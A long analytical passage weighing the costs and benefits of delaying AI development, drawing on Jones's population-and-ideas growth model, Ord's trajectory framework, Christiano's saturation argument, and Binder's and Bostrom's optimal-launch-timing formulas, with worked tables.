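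The economists who worry most about population decline are concerned with the long run, so none of this contradicts them. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick name slow growth as a main economic consequence. Geruso and Spears argue that slower progress is a bigger problem than paying for American pensions and health care. *Terra Incognita*, as quoted by Aris, predicts that world population will fall "first slowly, then fast" once it has peaked. A short delay starting now would end before even the slow decline began. The two economists also acknowledge that AI could change their whole outlook.

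### A decline that mostly hasn't started

World population is still growing, but the calculations so far assume that it starts shrinking on the first day of the delay. If the population reaches 9 billion around 2056, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect, it will grow by an average of about 0.3 percent a year until then.

Suppose a halt begins now and lasts fifty years, and the population grows by 0.3 percent a year for the first thirty years, then shrinks by 0.5 percent a year for the last twenty. The population is on average about 4 percent larger than today's, so it finds more ideas than a constant population would, and income at the end is about 0.9 percent higher. If the population instead shrinks by 2 percent a year after the peak, income ends up only 0.2 percent lower than with a constant population. So even with the earlier and more pessimistic of the two projected peaks, population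 decline adds almost nothing to the cost of a fifty-year halt, as long as ideas depend on the number of people in the world.

That condition matters because a person in Niger is currently far less likely to contribute to semiconductor physics than a person in South Korea. Jones says that long-run living standards depend on the total population of the countries that create ideas, which may eventually include the whole world. An immediate decline is the more realistic assumption for China, Germany, Japan and other research countries whose populations are already shrinking.

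On this narrower view, the row for a 1 percent decline, which implies a loss of 0.4 percent after ten years, is probably pessimistic for the next decade or two. South Korea is losing people of working age at about that rate. The gap between the two views also depends on policy. If universities and laboratories recruit more people from countries that are still growing, the number of people who create ideas can rise even as the populations of the old research countries fall.

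### More researchers from fewer people

A country's research effort depends on its number of researchers, which can grow while the population shrinks if a larger share of people do research. Jones leaves this possibility out of the basic model by assuming that everyone produces ideas. To keep growth at 1 percent with $\beta = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the number of researchers must rise by 3 percent a year. If the population also shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the *share* of people who do research must rise by 3.5 percent a year.

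| Period | Rise in the share needed, constant population | Rise needed, population shrinking 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9% | 11% |
| 10 years | 35% | 42% |
| 20 years | 82% | 101% |
| 50 years | 348% | 475% |

To keep growth at 1 percent for three years, a country with 1 percent of its workers in research would have to raise that share to 1.11 percent. That seems achievable, and existing AI could meet part of the need. If it made researchers 11 percent more effective, the country would need no extra researchers over those three years. After fifty years, the country would need nearly 6 percent of its workers in research, and the share would have to keep rising.

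Kortum also points to untapped talent. He expects Jones to object that making better use of people raises the level of technology without sustaining its growth, and he answers that it still delays the problem. Jones has the stronger argument for a permanent policy, but Kortum's is stronger for deciding whether to wait three years or ten, because a one-off improvement may be enough for that long.

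The same goes for better education. Jones doubts that it can make up for a falling population indefinitely, because what people can do after the same sixteen years of study would have to grow exponentially from one generation to the next. He finds no sign of this in data on individuals, but getting through a short delay doesn't require such sustained growth.

South Korea shows that an economy can keep growing for some time while its workforce shrinks. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Pieter Garicano says the country has lost about two million working-age people in six years, yet output growth is still quite high and the government still borrows cheaply. Fernández-Villaverde replies that South Korea is doing well, but much worse than it used to. Both can be right, and we would expect such a slowdown under Jones's model.

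### What falling birth rates have done so far

The strongest evidence against worrying about population decline comes from the past seventy years. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compares countries, and local labour markets within the United States, where birth rates fell by different amounts. Output per working-age adult grew faster where birth rates were lower, and total output was no smaller.

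The world's birth rate fell from 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to the summary in the Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026). Across countries, a birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people is associated with about 22 percent more output per working-age adult after 40 years and 29 percent more after 60 years.

Acemoglu and his co-authors think firms respond to a shortage of young workers by inventing and buying labour-saving machines. Places with lower birth rates produce a larger share of patents in areas such as automation and move towards high-tech industries. The economists found no support for several other explanations, such as more women taking jobs or parents investing more in each child.

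They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of a smaller population from the effect of an older one. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilian deaths left the age structure roughly unchanged. Countries with more military deaths were later richer per person, and countries with more civilian deaths were poorer. This fits the idea that scarce young workers encourage automation. But many civilians died where armies fought on their own soil and destroyed factories and towns, so the result for civilian deaths is hard to interpret.

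These results don't refute Jones. A country with few births can still use ideas from other countries, so a fall in the world's supply of ideas would hold back every country at once and wouldn't show up in a comparison between them. The world's population also grew throughout the period studied. The study does challenge the fear that an ageing country must quickly become poorer.

It also contains an argument against delaying AI. If countries cope with missing workers by adopting labour-saving technology, then a policy that blocks such technology makes it harder for them to cope. Jones's model omits this effect, so the tables above may understate what population decline adds to the cost of a delay. The size of the gap depends on what the delay restricts. The patents in the study were for information technology and automation in general, and most proposed delays would not restrict factory robots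 or existing software. The Stone Center warns against assuming that the past response will be enough, since China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

David Weil's estimate for the United States, in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (2026), covers more of the effects: the cost of supporting children and old people, the investment that new workers require, government debt, natural resources and the pace of technological progress. He finds that continued low fertility will probably lower living standards, but only slightly and only after a long adjustment. Raising fertility back to replacement would lower living standards for several decades, presumably because people would have to support and equip the extra children long before those children started work. So over a short delay, low birth rates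 may leave Americans slightly better off.

### The threshold in Jones's model

In a second part of his paper, Jones finds, more alarmingly, that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate may never recover growth. The delay he models is not a delay in AI, although the result sounds as if it could apply to one.

Jones assumes that parents care about their own consumption and about having descendants, and that raising children takes time. Parents don't consider that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. He sets the numbers so that the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year when families decide for themselves. He then works out what a planner who did count those ideas would choose.

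The answer depends on a quantity Jones calls knowledge per person, $x = A^{\beta}/N^{\lambda}$. In his units, the stock of ideas grows at the rate $1/x$, so $x = 100$ means growth of 1 percent a year and $x = 400$ means 0.25 percent. If the planner takes over at either level, the population eventually grows by 1.16 percent a year and income by 0.43 percent, forever. Jones calls this outcome the Expanding Cosmos. Parents would spend 46 percent of their time raising children, up from 12.5 percent.

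If the planner takes over after $x$ has passed about 1,020, when ideas are growing by less than 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. A planner values an extra child partly for the ideas that child will have, but when the stock of knowledge is very large relative to the number of people adding to it, one more person's ideas add almost nothing. The planner therefore chooses fewer births, the population eventually shrinks, and $x$ rises further, which makes extra births worth even less. By the time the planner's preferred population growth turns negative, at about $x = 1{,}600$, income can rise only another 31 percent.

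Jones doesn't say when the world would cross this threshold, but his equations imply a date. Here he uses $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 3/4$, and while families decide for themselves, $x$ changes at the rate

$$\dot x = \beta + \lambda\eta x = 2 + 0.00375\,x$$

Starting from growth of 1 percent a year, $x$ would take about 240 years to reach 1,020. After a fifty-year halt, $x$ would be about 230, and ideas would still be growing by 0.43 percent a year. A society that resumed AI development then, or decided to raise its birth rate instead, would be far from the threshold.

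The threshold also wouldn't stop AI from restoring growth. It marks the point where each additional child's ideas would add too little to be worth the time spent raising the child. AI researchers don't need parents to raise them, and developers could add many at once. If AI multiplied the world's research effort by a hundred at the threshold, the growth rate of ideas would rise by a factor of about 32 ($100^{3/4}$), from 0.1 percent a year to about 3 percent.

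Kortum doubts that crossing the threshold would be a disaster. He points out that at one particular value of $x$, the planner is indifferent between a future in which population and technology grow forever and one in which population shrinks and technological change gradually stops. Anyone who finds the second future terrible must think Jones has given the planner the wrong preferences. Kortum suggests that people may instead need to rethink their aversion to a slow-growth world. Someone who holds the impersonal view will probably prefer to change the planner's preferences.

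## Whether a delay postpones benefits or loses them for good

Supporters of a delay often say that waiting only postpones AI's benefits, while opponents say that the losses compound and never go away. Either side can be right, depending on what eventually ends humanity and on whether AI raises growth permanently or only once. In Jones's equations, people could use AI to restart growth even after a fifty-year halt, but they wouldn't recover the lost years.

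### The future as an area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, from today until humanity ends $\tau$ years from now. The height, $v(t)$, is the value of a year at time $t$, and the value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt = \bar v\,\tau$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average value of a year, and Ord doesn't discount later years.

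He leaves readers to decide what counts as value. A classical utilitarian would measure happiness minus suffering, and others might add knowledge, art or equality. The method requires only that value is roughly measurable and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Its curve can't represent moral rules that don't depend on value, such as Häggström's demand that most people consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

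Ord then describes four simple ways to change the future. An advancement brings every later stage of history forward by the same amount, such as one year. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain makes every later year better by the same fixed amount, as saving a species from extinction might. An enhancement makes every later year better by the same percentage, which could happen if humanity settled permanently on somewhat better values.

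| Change | New curve | Added value if the end date is fixed | Added value if the end moves with progress | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by $\delta$ years | $v(t+\delta)$ | $(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta$ | $-v_0\,\delta$ | Delay |
| Speed-up by a factor $\gamma$ | $v(\gamma t)$ | $(v_\tau - \bar v)(1 - 1/\gamma)\,\tau$ | $-\bar v\,(1 - 1/\gamma)\,\tau$ | Slow-down |
| Gain of size $g$ | $v(t) + g$ | $g\,\tau$ | The same | Loss |
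| Enhancement by a factor $\gamma$ | $\gamma\,v(t)$ | $(\gamma - 1)\,\bar v\,\tau$ | The same | Diminution |

In the table, $v_0$ is the value of a year today and $v_\tau$ the value of a year at humanity's end. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes. The value of an advancement doesn't depend on $\tau$, so bringing progress forward by a year is worth no more if humanity lasts a billion years than if it lasts a million, unless a year at the end of the longer future is worth more.

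If people build AI a few years later anyway, delaying it loses only the head start. In Ord's terms, that is a delay rather than the opposite of a speed-up, even though AI could make progress permanently faster. He makes the same point about farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers made it start earlier, but others would have invented it without them.

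A permanent halt is different from a delay or a slow-down. If the curve stayed at today's height when it could have risen to a hundred times that, humanity would lose nearly all of the area that could have been under it.

### Fixed and moving ends

To model a delay of $d$ years, Ord keeps the curve flat at its present height for $d$ years and then lets history take the course it would have taken. If humanity ends on a fixed date, the delay adds $d$ years like the present and removes the last $d$ years. If the end comes $d$ years later as well, the delay adds years and removes none. The change in the value of the future is then

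$$\text{fixed end: } -(v_\tau - v_0)\,d \qquad\qquad \text{moving end: } +v_0\,d$$

Suppose a year is worth 1 today and 100 at the end. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay replaces a year worth 100 with a year worth 1, for a net loss of 99. If the end also moves a year later, the delay adds a year worth 1 without removing any later year.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares advancing progress, when this also brings humanity's end forward, to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. By the same comparison, a delay is like playing an early track twice. The listener still hears the whole album if the end moves back by the same amount, but misses the last song if the end is fixed.

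A fixed end might be the death of the Sun or a supervolcano eruption. If people build AI safely and live very well until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, a three-year pause in the 2020s wouldn't change that end date. People would spend three more years with today's diseases and poverty, and three fewer years living as well as humans ever will.

One example of a moving end is that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it within a few years, and everyone dies. A three-year delay would then give 8 billion people three more years of ordinary life, and they would lose only a few years of better technology just before the end. Ord's example is a weapon more accessible and more destructive than nuclear bombs, which leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. He also lists nuclear war, running out of resources, and a slow decline into bureaucracy or decadence.

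Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. With the numbers above, though, even a small chance of a fixed end counts heavily. If $p$ is the probability that the date is fixed, the expected effect of a one-year delay is

$$-99p + (1-p) = 1 - 100p$$

The delay is harmful in expectation if $p$ is above 1 percent. Ord calculates a threshold of 10 percent for a future whose final years are ten times as good as the present. He thinks this may be a promising way to rescue the case for faster progress. The same argument makes a pure delay look bad to anyone who expects a very good future, unless the delay makes that future more likely.

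These calculations assume that a year of life today is worth having. Some people think the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives. If they are right, and further progress would end factory farming, $v_0$ is negative and a delay is harmful even when the end moves.

Many dangers, such as nuclear war, aren't tied to a particular date or stage of discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risks, and a delay adds years of exposure to them. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, and nearly every year is worth 100, its future is worth about 100 million. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of losing that future lowers its expected value by 100, about as much as the one-year delay itself does. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay that raises the chance of survival by one in a million gains about as much as it loses, which is the reasoning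 behind Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

Ord thinks economists have overlooked the question of what happens at the end because their models usually let progress continue forever. In these models, each generation can have the benefits that the next one would have had, and there is no final generation to lose out. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme.

Economists who discount later wellbeing have another reason to dislike a delay. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, delaying a benefit by three years makes it worth about 3 percent less today, even if people eventually receive all of it. Ord objects that discounting would justify faster progress only by giving less weight to the people who live at the end.

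### Is everyone 24 percent poorer, or is progress 2.7 years late?

Economic losses from a delay can look permanent or temporary depending on how people describe them. Suppose income per person grows by 1 percent a year before AI and 10 percent a year afterwards, and a delay postpones AI by three years. The table sets income at 100 on the date AI would have arrived without the delay.

| Years after AI's original date | Income without the delay | Income with the delay | Gap |
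|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 103 | 24% |
| 10 | 272 | 208 | 24% |
| 20 | 739 | 564 | 24% |
| 30 | 2,009 | 1,533 | 24% |

For three years, growth is 9 percentage points lower than it would have been. After that, both incomes grow at the same rate, so the gap stays the same in percentage terms:

$$1 - e^{-(0.10-0.01)\times 3} = 1 - e^{-0.27} \approx 24\%$$

(This treats growth as continuous. If growth compounds once a year, the gap is 23 percent.)

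With the delay, people reach every income level above 103 only 2.7 years later. For example, they reach 200 after 9.6 years instead of 6.9. The lag is slightly shorter than the delay because incomes still grow 3 percent during the delay, and that growth would take about 0.3 years at the faster rate.

Both descriptions are true because, as Ord notes, shifting an exponential curve sideways has the same effect as changing its height by a fixed percentage. So an opponent who says everyone will be a quarter poorer forever and a supporter who says progress will be less than three years late may agree about every number in the table.

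The percentage is the better guide to what the delay does to a particular person. Someone who dies in the tenth year can't move her life 2.7 years later to make up for the delay, so she is 24 percent poorer in each of her last seven years. The lag is more useful for judging whether a delay damages civilisation's prospects. By the thirtieth year, people are fifteen times as rich as at the start instead of twenty times, but they can expect to reach twenty times before the thirty-third.

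The gap in dollars keeps growing, but the harm grows more slowly. If each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, being 24 percent poorer does the same harm at an income of 200 as at 2,000, equal to losing about 0.4 of a doubling.

The gap doesn't have to last. Suppose AI makes people ten times richer and then growth stops, perhaps because AI has nothing left to discover. People reach that level after 23 years without the delay and after 25.7 years with it. From then on, their incomes are the same in both cases. The gap also closes if AI brings 23 years of fast growth, whenever it arrives, and growth then returns to 1 percent.

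Closing the gap limits the loss but doesn't undo it, because people have still spent more than two decades with less. For a temporary delay, Ord's formula uses the value of a year when the effect ends instead of at the end of history. If the effect of a one-year delay wears off when a year is worth 5, the loss is about 4 instead of 99.

The economy might also catch up by growing faster after the delay. If people used those three years to test robots or simplify drug approval, and the economy then grew 12 percent a year instead of 10, the gap would close in 13.5 years. If skills or factories decayed during the delay, the gap would widen. Clancy's trillion-dollar figure also depends on the gap staying open.

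A plateau, or at least much slower growth, is more plausible in the very long run. An income that grew by 10 percent a year for a thousand years would end up more than $10^{43}$ times as large, which is hard to reconcile with any physical limit. Ord suggests that the value of a civilisation spreading through space might eventually grow with the cube of time, as the volume it occupies would. In that case, a 2.7-year delay would reduce the value by about 0.8 percent after a thousand years and by almost nothing after a million. But incomes could grow exponentially for several decades before any such limit mattered, so the income gap caused by a delay might well last for the rest of the lives of people alive today.

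### Which losses last

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *speeding up development*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead divides the benefits of trying to improve the world into three types. Proximate benefits are short-run and fairly predictable, such as saving a life. Speeding up development brings forward economic growth, new technology or better laws. A trajectory change alters the direction of history, and the main example is making extinction less likely. A delay can cause losses of all three types, and these losses last for very different lengths of time.

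| Loss | Type | Do people get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| People die who would have lived to benefit from AI | Proximate | No |
| Everyone has less during the delay | Proximate | No, but the loss is limited to those years |
| Most technology arrives late | Development | Yes, a few years later |
| Some galaxies move out of reach | Trajectory | No |
| Humanity settles permanently on worse values | Trajectory | No, though a delay could also lead to better ones |

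People who die because a cure came too late lose the most as individuals. If AI would have cured a woman's cancer and then slowed ageing, she loses decades or centuries of life. Ord's curve shows the value of each year summed across everyone alive, so the area under it hardly changes if other people live equally good lives in her place. On the person-affecting view, this is a serious omission, because curing a later patient can't compensate her for dying.

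The survivors also have less during the delay. In the growth example, average income over those three years is about 13 percent lower than it would have been. A family that can't afford better housing in 2028 may move in 2031, but its children will have spent three years in the old flat. These losses are permanent, but they stop growing when AI arrives. After that, technology and income still lag behind where they would have been.

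A delay mostly just postpones new technology. Ord points out that a scientific discovery usually isn't a permanent gain, because someone else would have made it later. If researchers find a new battery material in 2033 instead of 2030, everyone born after 2033 still grows up with it. But later technology can't replace some things, such as a species that dies out or a language that loses its last speaker during the delay. If AI could have helped people save or record them, the loss lasts as long as anyone would have valued them.

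If AI is what makes it possible to settle other galaxies, a delay would put some of them permanently out of reach. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies away, and even a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could no longer catch up with some that it could have reached a few years earlier. By rough estimates, the loss is about one ten-billionth of the reachable resources a year, or three ten-billionths for a three-year delay. That is enormous in absolute terms, but cutting the probability of extinction by a billionth would more than make up for it.

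A delay could matter far more if it changed humanity's values permanently. Suppose that whoever controls the first superintelligence can decide what humanity aims at from then on. A delay that changed who that was, or gave people time to reach wiser views, would change the value of every later year. If each of those years were even 1 percent worse, a future worth 100 million would lose 1 million, about ten thousand times the loss from a one-year delay with a fixed end. Nobody knows whether a delay would make the outcome better or worse. A cautious company might lose its lead to a government that wants to entrench its own power, or voters might use the time to insist on limits to anyone's power over AI. This is a reason to care about how people use a delay, but we can't count it as a loss from every delay.

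### What changes when the population is shrinking

In Ord's model, a pure delay postpones everything, including population change. During an AI delay, however, people go on ageing and having fewer children, so population decline stays on nearly the same schedule. If the population eventually shrinks by 1 percent a year and reaches a million people in about 900 years, a three-year AI delay leaves three fewer years to build AI before then.

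A smaller population also means that fewer people miss out, as with Clancy's total. With 7 billion people, as in the UN's low projection for 2100, the total loss from the same delay would be about 15 percent smaller than it would be today, though each person would lose just as much.

Population ageing, by contrast, increases the share of living people who die during a delay and miss whatever AI would have brought them. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so roughly 2.3 percent of the people alive at the start of a three-year delay die before it ends. In a population of constant size with a life expectancy of 80, one person in eighty dies each year, and the three-year share rises to about 3.7 percent. It would be higher still in a shrinking population with the same life expectancy, because more of its people would be old.

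How the missing births affect the curve depends on the reader's theory of value. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a year with half as many equally happy people is half as valuable, while on an average view its value is unchanged. Ord's framework works with both views if the average view averages wellbeing within each year, not across everyone who ever lives.

On the total view, population decline could turn a postponed benefit into a lasting loss. Suppose that the population is shrinking by 0.5 percent a year, that AI raises fertility exactly to replacement when it arrives, and that the population then stays constant forever. Each year of delay would leave the world with fewer people permanently:

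| Length of delay | Permanent fall in population |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 4.9% |
| 20 years | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 22% |

In Ord's terms this is a diminution, so even a 1.5 percent shortfall would add up to a vast loss over a long future. But all three assumptions are doubtful. World population is still growing, so a three-year delay now would end well before the decline began. It isn't clear why AI would raise fertility, though cheaper childcare and longer healthy lives might help. And if it did, fertility would be unlikely to settle exactly at replacement. A population that grew by 1 percent a year could make up a 1.5 percent shortfall in about eighteen months.

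### Christiano's case that progress barely matters in the long run

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that faster progress has little effect on how well people will live in the very distant future. He agrees that faster progress is enormously valuable for people living in the next century, and perhaps the next five centuries. But technology and wealth will reach physical limits long before humanity has to end. After that, people will live in what he calls a "saturated" world, where nearly everything worth discovering is already known, and it will make little difference to them whether their ancestors discovered it in 2100 or 2103.

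He imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The people of the nineteenth century would have much better lives, but afterwards the same events would just happen a hundred years sooner. The same reasoning suggests that a short AI delay would harm the people alive at the time and the next few generations, and then its effects would fade.

Christiano argues that most problems capable of changing the future permanently come from human activity, so faster progress brings on the problems almost as quickly as the means to solve them. He is answering the claim that a richer and more advanced society copes better with problems. The *relative* speed of different kinds of progress matters more. Society is safer if people learn to control a dangerous technology before they learn to build it, and making both discoveries a year earlier doesn't change their order.

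One critic objected that some dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, arise regardless of how far research has progressed. Reaching a defence against them a year sooner removes a year of exposure. Christiano accepted this reasoning but put the combined risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens at less than 0.01 percent a year. On that estimate, a three-year delay adds less than 0.03 percentage points of risk, even if AI would have removed all the risk from those sources. Ord gives a much lower limit for natural extinction risk, less than 1 in 1,000 per *century*, because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries.

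Another reader pointed out that replacing a year of the present with a year of the saturated world could be worth a great deal. Christiano conceded that this gain could have been decisive if the numbers had been different. But starting earlier lets people reach only a tiny fraction more of the universe's resources, so he thinks small changes in the chance of having a long future matter more.

Ord's analysis supports that reader's view more than Christiano's does. If civilisation eventually fills billions of worlds, a single extra year at the plateau could be worth more than all of human history so far, and a one-year delay would lose that year if the end date is fixed. If a year at the plateau is worth 100 times as much as a year today, the net loss is worth 99 years like the present. Reducing the risk of extinction is probably worth much more than gaining that extra year, because the value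 of survival grows with the length of the plateau and the value of one extra year doesn't. Concluding that faster progress is harmful requires evidence that it also brings the end closer, which a plateau alone doesn't provide.

Neither argument fits an AI delay exactly, since both mostly concern moving all progress forward or back together. Ord allows that it might be right to advance moral and institutional progress while delaying some scientific and technological progress, if that scientific and technological progress is what endangers humanity. But an AI delay could also slow the parts people want to advance, including alignment research. Christiano calls faster AI progress a huge boon for the present generation, but thinks understanding where AI is heading is probably more important, because that understanding makes a bad outcome less likely instead of only changing when it happens.

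## How long a delay is worth having

A delay is worth extending as long as another year lowers the probability of catastrophe enough to make up for what people lose by waiting. Several researchers have used this idea to derive formulas for the best length of a delay. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the answer can be eight months or 29 years, depending on the formula. The answers differ mostly because some formulas use one person's chance of dying as the background risk, while others use humanity's chance of dying out.

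### When humanity should launch

The simplest model is Binder's, from 2021, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. Binder assumes that people care only about whether humanity gets a long and good future. In each year without superintelligence, there is a small chance $\lambda$ that something else, such as an engineered pathogen, wipes humanity out. People can launch a superintelligent system whenever they like. An aligned one makes humanity safe for good, and a misaligned one kills everyone. If $p(t)$ is the catastrophe probability for a launch at time $t$, the chance of success is

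$$e^{-\lambda t}\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. People should therefore wait while the chance of a safe launch, $1-p$, grows by more than $\lambda$ a year in proportion to its size, and launch when its growth slows to $\lambda$. If safety work cuts $p$ at a steady proportional rate $r$, that moment comes when

$$p = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}$$

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the probability that launching causes a catastrophe falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch when that probability reaches about 1 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, this takes about 29 years. Never launching is the worst choice in this model, however dangerous the system is, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to disaster.

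Binder also points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a war each year, then under the same formula it should launch at a catastrophe probability of about 9 percent. A researcher who publishes a safety technique could therefore make the world less safe, because the technique might lower the risk enough for that government to launch while the risk is still far too high for everyone else.

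### The 97 percent result

Bostrom uses each living person's chance of dying in place of humanity's chance of extinction, which Binder uses. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it.

World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years. He then supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

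$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 97\%$$

If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good. All these limits apply to the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom thinks some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher.

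This result compares launching now with never launching, but most supporters of a delay want something in between. Launching now with a 90 percent risk can be better for the average lifespan than never launching and still be much worse than launching five years later.

In the discussion of the paper, one commenter compared a 97 percent risk of extinction with killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, yet nearly everyone would call the second monstrous. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 percent risk acceptable, only shown its effect on life expectancy, and that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting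 technology advance. His reply is fair, but it implies that life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch.

### A formula for the best wait

Bostrom next lets people choose when to launch. In the formula below, $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The death rate after a successful launch, $m_1$, is 1/1400. The catastrophe probability starts at $p_0$ and falls at the rate $r$. If people launch at time $t$, the average person can expect to live for

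$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\bigl(1-p_0 e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

more years. The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The sum is largest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If this comes out at zero or less, people should launch at once.

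Take an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. A yearly fall of 10 percent means $r = -\ln(0.9) \approx 0.105$, so

$$t^* = \frac{1}{0.105}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.2 \times 0.130}{0.0243}\right) \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

or about eight months. The wait is short because the gains and losses are almost equal from the start. In the first year, safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by about 2 percentage points. Over the same year, 2.5 percent of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is also about 2 percent of everyone. When two numbers are this close, a small change in either one can move the best launch date by years.

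| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

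These are Bostrom's values, with one correction. His table gives 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, but his formula gives 31.4.

The waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. When it improves very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit, and when it hardly improves, people die during the wait for almost no gain in safety. The top row shows the extreme case of no improvement, where launching immediately is best even at a 95 percent risk, because waiting would never lower the risk and people would eventually die of other causes. Nobody who proposes a delay believes that safety research achieves nothing, so that row isn't evidence against their proposals.

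Replacing the 1,400-year figure with a million years shortens the best wait in the 20 percent case only from eight months to about five. One commenter had objected that 1,400 is arbitrary and that, with a million years, launching at once would be best under the formula in all but the extreme cases. A much smaller benefit makes more difference. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait would be almost eleven years.

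### Discounting, better lives and caution

In Bostrom's basic formula, a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as one in 2030. When he discounts future years by 3 percent a year, the best delay gets longer in most cases. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life a successful launch offers are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. Because the possible gain is less than twice what people stand to lose, the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

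Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after the launch is twice as good, impatient people no longer want to put the launch off, and the worthwhile delays get shorter again. Beyond a certain point, further improvement barely changes these delays, because people already care mainly about surviving to see the new life.

Bostrom then assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lives. He points out that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. He uses a typical value from health economists' measurements of this caution, under which doubling the (discounted) length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable.

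| Assumptions, with risk falling 10% a year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years |
| With discounting, better life and caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even the cautious people in the last row launch at a high risk, about 18 percent if the risk started at 20 percent and about 21 percent if it started at 50 percent. Bostrom's changes move the best date by a few years in either direction, but it always comes before the risk is low.

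### A short pause once AGI exists

So far, people could launch at any moment and safety improved at a constant pace. In Bostrom's fuller model, they first have to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), and can then pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the real system to study, and to slow down after they have fixed the most obvious problems. One of his schedules looks like this:

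| Period after AGI exists | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next 5 years | 5% |
| After that | 2% |

Bostrom keeps the discounting, the better life and the caution. If AGI existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends at the end of a period in his schedule, where the value of waiting drops suddenly, so the precise lengths depend on where he drew the lines between periods. Even with different lines, the first year or so with a finished system would be worth much more than later years if safety work speeds up as he expects. On his schedule, a 20 percent risk falls to about 10 percent in those 1.3 years and then, falling by 5 percent a year, takes more than thirteen years to halve again.

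Amodei's case for slowing down now instead of in 2023 is similar, but Bostrom goes further. He argues that if people can also choose how quickly to build AGI, they should often build it sooner to reach the period of fast safety work, then pause before launching it. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is ten years away, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of the original date.

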